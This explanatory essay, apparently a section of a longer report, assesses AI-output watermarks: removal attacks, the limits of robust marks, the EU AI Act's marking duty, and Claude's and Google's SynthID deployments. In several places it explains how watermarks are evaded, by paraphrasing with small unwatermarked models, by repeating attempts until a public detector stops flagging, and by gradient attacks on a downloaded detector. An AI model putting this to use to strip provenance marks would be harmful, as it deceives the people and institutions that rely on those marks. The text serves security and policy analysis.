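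The 10.5% is also an average over 21 combinations of watermark and edit type, including single-word edits that never defeated Adaptive. A sensible attacker would use whichever edits work best. After human review, the highest success rates were 48.6% for SIR, 22.7% for the green-list scheme and 18.1% for Adaptive, an average of about 30%. These figures are rough because they rely on small samples. The SIR rate, for example, depends on 13 approvals out of 20 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 61%.

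Some of the rejections may also be due to chance, since a reader comparing two equally good texts will sometimes prefer the original. Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the attack with a cheaper judge, which had an F1 score of 69.8%, because running their best one, a specially trained GPT-4o, at every step would have cost too much. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and the group acknowledged that better judges might make the attack viable.

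Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a judge from 2026. The closest study, *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five removal attacks on six watermarks, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One attack, like the random walk, proposes rewrites and uses a quality check to choose among them. On a collection of web text, it removed between 59% and 93% of the detected marks, depending on the watermark and the model. However, only 23% to 50% of its outputs both lost a detected mark and passed an automatic quality test. Having a language model reword the passage did better, at 40% to 85%. The quality test used a 2024 model as its judge and no human raters, so the study doesn't show whether a modern judge would make the random walk effective.

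The low success rates in *Sandcastles in the Storm* are good evidence against the random walk as a practical tool, but much weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. They suggest that the random walk was never the most worrying attack. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) also reports that random-walk rewriting makes text less useful and can take four times as long as ordinary generation. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) present a watermark that influences grammatical choices, such as whether a sentence is active or passive. Detectors still found it in every text after a 50-step random walk, but in only 10% to 12% after a paraphrasing model had restructured the sentences. They say they designed it to trace where text came from, not to resist tampering.

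### Watermarks built for limited changes

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage a watermark can survive when the attacker may change only part of it. Three of the paper's authors were among the six who wrote the earlier impossibility proof. The paper treats the mark as a hidden string of symbols that the detector compares with the key. It proves that no detector can reliably recognise the mark once an attacker can alter more than 1 − 1/q of the symbols, where q is the number of values each symbol can take. For a string of bits, this limit is half. The paper also constructs marks that survive independent changes to any smaller share of the symbols.

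If an attacker replaces every bit of a watermarked string with a coin flip, about half the bits change, and the result is a random string with no trace of the original. A detector that flagged it would have to flag other random strings too. If the attacker instead flips a random 45% of the bits in a 10,000-bit string, about 5,500 still match. Chance would produce 5,000 matches with a standard deviation of 50, so anyone with the key can still easily detect the mark.

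This threshold applies to hidden symbols, and an edit can change many of them with little noticeable effect. Francati and colleagues found that an ordinary crop and resize flipped about half of the hidden bits in one recent image watermark, which defeated the detector although the picture looked the same. Their positive result is compatible with the impossibility proof because it holds only when the attacker alters a limited number of symbols, whereas the random walk can replace the entire answer.

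Other designers have tried to put the mark in the content of an output, which rewording and routine image edits don't change. Suppose the 1,000 good answers form 100 groups of ten, each group with its own content, and the key marks one whole group. A paraphraser can move among the answers in that group without losing the mark, so an attacker has to change the content to remove it. The strong standard allows such changes, but these semantic watermarks are meant to survive only changes that preserve content.

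They also need the model to have several different things it could say or depict. *PASA* (2026), which proposes a semantic watermark for text, includes a theorem that makes this exact. If the model produces meaning k with probability pₖ and the false positive rate is α, then the smallest possible share of missed outputs is:

Σₖ max(0, pₖ − α)

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% must miss at least 90% of outputs when there are ten equally likely meanings, but could in principle catch them all when there are 100. A scheme can improve on these limits somewhat by changing how often the model chooses each meaning, though this degrades the output to some degree. Treating more answers as equivalent makes the mark harder to remove by editing, but leaves fewer distinct meanings to carry it.

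In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) accept weak detection of single outputs. Their method generates several candidate images and uses the key to select one according to its content. The detection rate for one image can't exceed the false positive rate multiplied by the number of candidates, so with 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, it is at most 32%. In their tests with 32 candidates, the AUROC was 0.920 for single images and 1.000 for sets of ten, so the method is better suited to checking a social media account than a single picture.

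Yossef and colleagues argue that such marks should be hard to remove because someone who sees only the output can't tell which details the prompt requested and which the model chose at random, and changing the requested details would spoil the intended meaning. This is a reasonable defence against a stranger who finds the picture online. But the attacker in the impossibility proof has the prompt, as does a student who typed it, and anyone with the prompt knows which details the model was free to choose.

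## Up to 2026: the practical defence and watermarks in use

The practical defence of watermarking starts from the fact that most people who post an AI picture or hand in an AI-written essay never try to remove the watermark, whereas the attacker in the impossibility proof will make hundreds of edits to do so. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that detectors can still identify most AI-generated content. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the impossibility proof, also conceded that weak watermarks can make misuse more difficult.

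A hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell, shared amid speculation about his health in the summer of 2026, gave defenders of watermarking a good example. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, people took screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms, but Google's watermark survived and showed that it was AI-made. The first screenshot would have removed signed metadata. Whoever made the picture presumably didn't know about the watermark or didn't bother to remove it.

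How much this helps depends on what the detector is needed for. Suppose 1,000 people each post an AI picture on a platform, 50 of them remove the watermark, and the detector finds 95% of the others. The platform can then label about 900 pictures, which is very useful if it wants to tell its users which pictures are AI-generated. It doesn't help an election official who worries mainly about the 50 pictures without watermarks. Brookings accepts this, and expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

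The defence also depends on removal staying inconvenient. Once someone puts an attack in a free app, anyone else may be able to use it in a few seconds, even if it took a researcher a month to develop.

### Why longer texts are harder to clean

Kirchenbauer and colleagues added a statistical argument in their June 2023 paper on the reliability of watermarks. Rewording usually leaves fragments of the original text, and a detector can find even a faint signal if it has enough text.

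In the earlier example, a passage of 200 tokens had 130 on the green list, 30 more than expected by chance, which gave a z-score of 4.2. If rewording removes half of that excess, 15 extra green tokens remain and z falls to 2.1. An 800-token passage that started with the same share of green tokens and lost half its excess would still have 60 extra, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so z would be 4.2. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

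If a share s of the signal survives, the text has to be 1/s² times as long to reach the same score. The 200 tokens become 3,200 when a quarter survives and 20,000 when a tenth does. Twenty thousand tokens is roughly 15,000 words, which is longer than almost any student essay.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people had heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens to identify it at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is about 600 words, which is shorter than most essays but longer than nearly all social media posts.

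The surviving fragments need to be phrases because the detector works out each token's list from the tokens before it. Suppose someone keeps 70% of the tokens, chosen at random, and replaces the rest. If the watermark depends on one preceding token, a token and the one before it both survive 49% of the time, and the text has to be about four times as long for equally reliable detection. With four preceding tokens, only 17% of the signal survives, and the text has to be about 35 times as long. Real paraphrases do less damage because people tend to keep names, quotations and whole stock phrases.

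If none of the original wording survives, s is zero and the expected z-score is zero, however long the text is. Software designed to remove watermarks can also succeed without replacing every word, and the attack by Hwang and colleagues still worked on passages of 600 tokens. Length therefore protects a watermark well against a person who rewords an essay by hand, but much less against such software.

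### What European law asks for

Watermarking became part of a legal duty in the European Union on 2 August 2026, when Article 50(2) of the AI Act began to apply to new generative AI systems. The article requires companies that provide these systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". For systems already on the market, the duty applies from 2 December, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

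The Act doesn't define "robust" in practical terms. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out measures that companies can adopt to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026).

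Signatories promise that their marks will withstand typical processing. For images, this includes compression, screenshots, cropping, and printing and scanning. For text, it includes replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating a passage into another language and back. The promise about deliberate attacks is looser, because signatories have to assess how well their marks resist removal, regeneration and copying, but they choose which attacks are plausible enough to consider. All of these commitments apply only as far as is technically feasible, and the robustness measure sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against their own benchmarks.

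This is close to the weak standard, so a company can comply without defeating the attacker in the impossibility proof. But it is a demanding version of that standard because it treats paraphrasing as an ordinary change to text, and paraphrasing seriously weakened the research watermarks of 2023. A company whose text watermark fails after one paraphrase would presumably have to argue that nothing better was feasible.

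Images, audio and video normally need at least signed metadata and a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. Plain text has nowhere to put metadata, so it gets only the watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues require a watermark in any free-form text of more than 200 tokens, though they accept that it may be less reliable than in a very long text. In the z-score example, the untouched passage only just passed a threshold of 4, which shows how little margin there is at that length.

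Companies may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output. A fingerprint is a condensed description of a file that software can look up later to identify a picture even if someone has removed its watermark. Under the Code, companies can't rely on logs or fingerprints alone, and they must safeguard users' privacy.

### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's tournament method. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with the watermark, including several released before the law took effect. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to Europe.

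Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark's signal is weak in short passages, factual text, light proofreading and code, where comments leave more room for it than the instructions do. These limits arise because the watermark needs a choice of words.

Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite that replaces every word, and adds that one could question whether such a text is still AI-generated. That question is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but not if a second AI model did, because the text is then entirely machine-written and the watermark is gone. Anthropic's later support page lists paraphrasing and translation among the reasons why Claude's text may carry no detectable mark.

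A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because the detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole essay carries the watermark. A university that treated the watermark as proof of cheating would accuse the student even though they did all the thinking and wrote the original essay.

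Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a detection rate, before or after editing. Outsiders therefore have to judge Claude's watermark from research on similar schemes.

Tools that promised to remove the watermark appeared within days of the August announcement, but almost none came with evidence that they worked. Checking whether the watermark is gone requires a detector with the key, and Anthropic had not yet released one, so neither sellers nor customers could test the tools. Stripping out invisible characters would achieve nothing, because Anthropic's method doesn't add any, but paraphrasing the whole text might well work. The poor evidence for these tools is therefore little guide to how robust the watermark is.

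### SynthID on images

Google has more experience with images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind built to watermark all of Google's AI-generated pictures. The developers train one neural network to mark the finished picture and another to read the mark. They train the two together so that people can't see the mark but the second network can still find it after cropping, compression or filtering.

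This training minimises the average number of mistakes over many random edits. Security depends on the worst edit, because an attacker will look for it. Gowal and colleagues test 30 basic edits, from rotations to photo filters. A detector that always failed on one of them and never on the other 29 would have an average detection rate of 97%, but an attacker who found that edit would succeed every time.

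Training for the worst case remains largely unsolved, and Gowal and colleagues, engineers who run a watermark on billions of pictures, say that perfect security is impossible. As in the raise-the-cost argument, they aim to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. In particular, they want attacks to be computationally infeasible at scale for someone who can use the system but has no copy of the networks.

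They also made sure that the watermark survives when weak off-the-shelf models regenerate a picture. This doesn't show how it fares against strong models. The theorem by Saberi and colleagues on faint watermarks is a reason for concern, because better diffusion models help the attacker.

The watermark depends on the content of each picture, which makes it harder to forge by copying it from one picture to another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest combining it with fingerprints, so that a picture counts as genuine Google output only if it carries the right watermark and matches a stored record.

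Pictures that people have already published are another difficulty. Google can update its detector whenever researchers discover a new attack, but it can't change the watermarks in those pictures, so any weakness in an old version of the watermark remains.

PPC Land reports that Google had used SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID to images alongside signed metadata. It extended SynthID to audio in July, and in October it announced that it was expanding its marking work to text in the EU.

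In July, Ars Technica published *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), whose headline adds that the watermark "doesn't solve AI misinformation". Even a watermark that nobody could remove can't identify pictures from generators that don't use it. Pictures can also lose their marks, so when OpenAI's checker finds none, the result doesn't show whether the picture came from OpenAI's tools.

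### Who should be able to use the detector

A watermark is of little use to the public if only the company that added it can read it. The Code requires companies to offer detection free of charge, except for heavy use of smaller companies' detectors, and to give the general public access if the public may see the content. People can already check a picture by uploading it to Google's Gemini app (*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), and PPC Land reports that they had run 50 million checks in the app by May 2026. OpenAI has a public page that checks images, audio files and PDFs.

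The danger is that a public detector also tells attackers when they have succeeded. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that people can keep changing a text until the detector stops flagging it. If each attempt has a chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

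1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The attacker needs a detector to tell which of the ten versions are clean. Sadasivan and colleagues used access to a detector in one of their 2023 attacks. The Code recommends limits on how often someone can query a detector. Such limits make it harder to study a watermark through thousands of queries, but they would have to be very strict to stop an attacker from checking ten versions.

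Letting anyone download the detector itself would be even riskier. Gowal and colleagues note that attackers who have the detector can remove the watermark particularly easily, because they can calculate which tiny changes will stop it from detecting the watermark.

As an exception for text, companies may restrict detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until more reliable ones exist. Bontcheva and colleagues say this is because the results may mislead people, but the restriction also denies attackers a way to check whether their attacks worked. Anthropic has restricted its detector in this way, offering a private preview to eligible organisations, including educational ones, and to selected businesses that need to check their own output. This disadvantages people without access. For example, a student can't run the test that a university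 used to accuse them.

By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their detectors work together, so that people needn't try each company's in turn. Goedecke thinks this will force companies to publish how their watermarks work, which he considers incompatible with security. This seems too pessimistic, because a keyed watermark's security depends on keeping the key secret, and researchers have already published the method behind SynthID-Text. The Code also allows companies to pass queries to one another's detectors, which doesn't require sharing keys. Another option is a publicly readable signpost in the content that tells people which detector to use. Freshfields notes that the second draft would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video, whereas the final version makes it one of several options.

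### Models that add no watermark

Goedecke's main argument, which is harder to answer, is that even if the law eventually leads every large AI company to watermark its text, anyone can still have a small model without a watermark reword it. He thinks even tiny models on a personal computer are good enough for this. The experiments of 2023 support him, since a single rewording by a model with 7 billion parameters hid about half of the watermarked passages from detection, and small models have improved greatly since then.

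His claim that text watermarks will "always" be trivial to remove goes further than this evidence supports. The claim holds for watermarks in the choice of words, including the one Claude uses. A watermark in the meaning of a text might survive rewording, although such schemes need more freedom over content than many prompts allow.

People can also avoid watermarked models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* lists open models without watermarks among the reasons watermarking can't be relied on by itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with ordinary software, which chooses words without a watermarking key. In early 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that someone with an equally good model would have no reason to use the watermarked one. The closer open-weight models come to the best closed ones, the more people have such an alternative.

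Switching to an open-weight model takes some effort. The best ones are far too large for a home computer, so most people would use them through a hosting company, and Goedecke expects hosting companies to add watermarks too. Developers can also train a watermark into a model's weights, so that it appears whatever software people use. The Council on Foreign Relations cites research in which such watermarks survived some editing, but this approach wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. Rewording watermarked text is easier than switching because it needs only a small model.

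In a later post, *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke argues that text watermarks will catch hardly anyone new, because the model's habits of phrasing already give careless users away and a suspicious reader can paste a more careful user's text into a classifier such as Pangram. He adds that a watermark, like a classifier, gives only a probability. This overlooks the main advantage of a key, which is that a university can calculate the false positive rate in advance without knowing how its students write. That matters considerably to a student facing an accusation. But the key helps only if the watermark has survived, and only the organisations in Anthropic's preview can check Claude's text for one.
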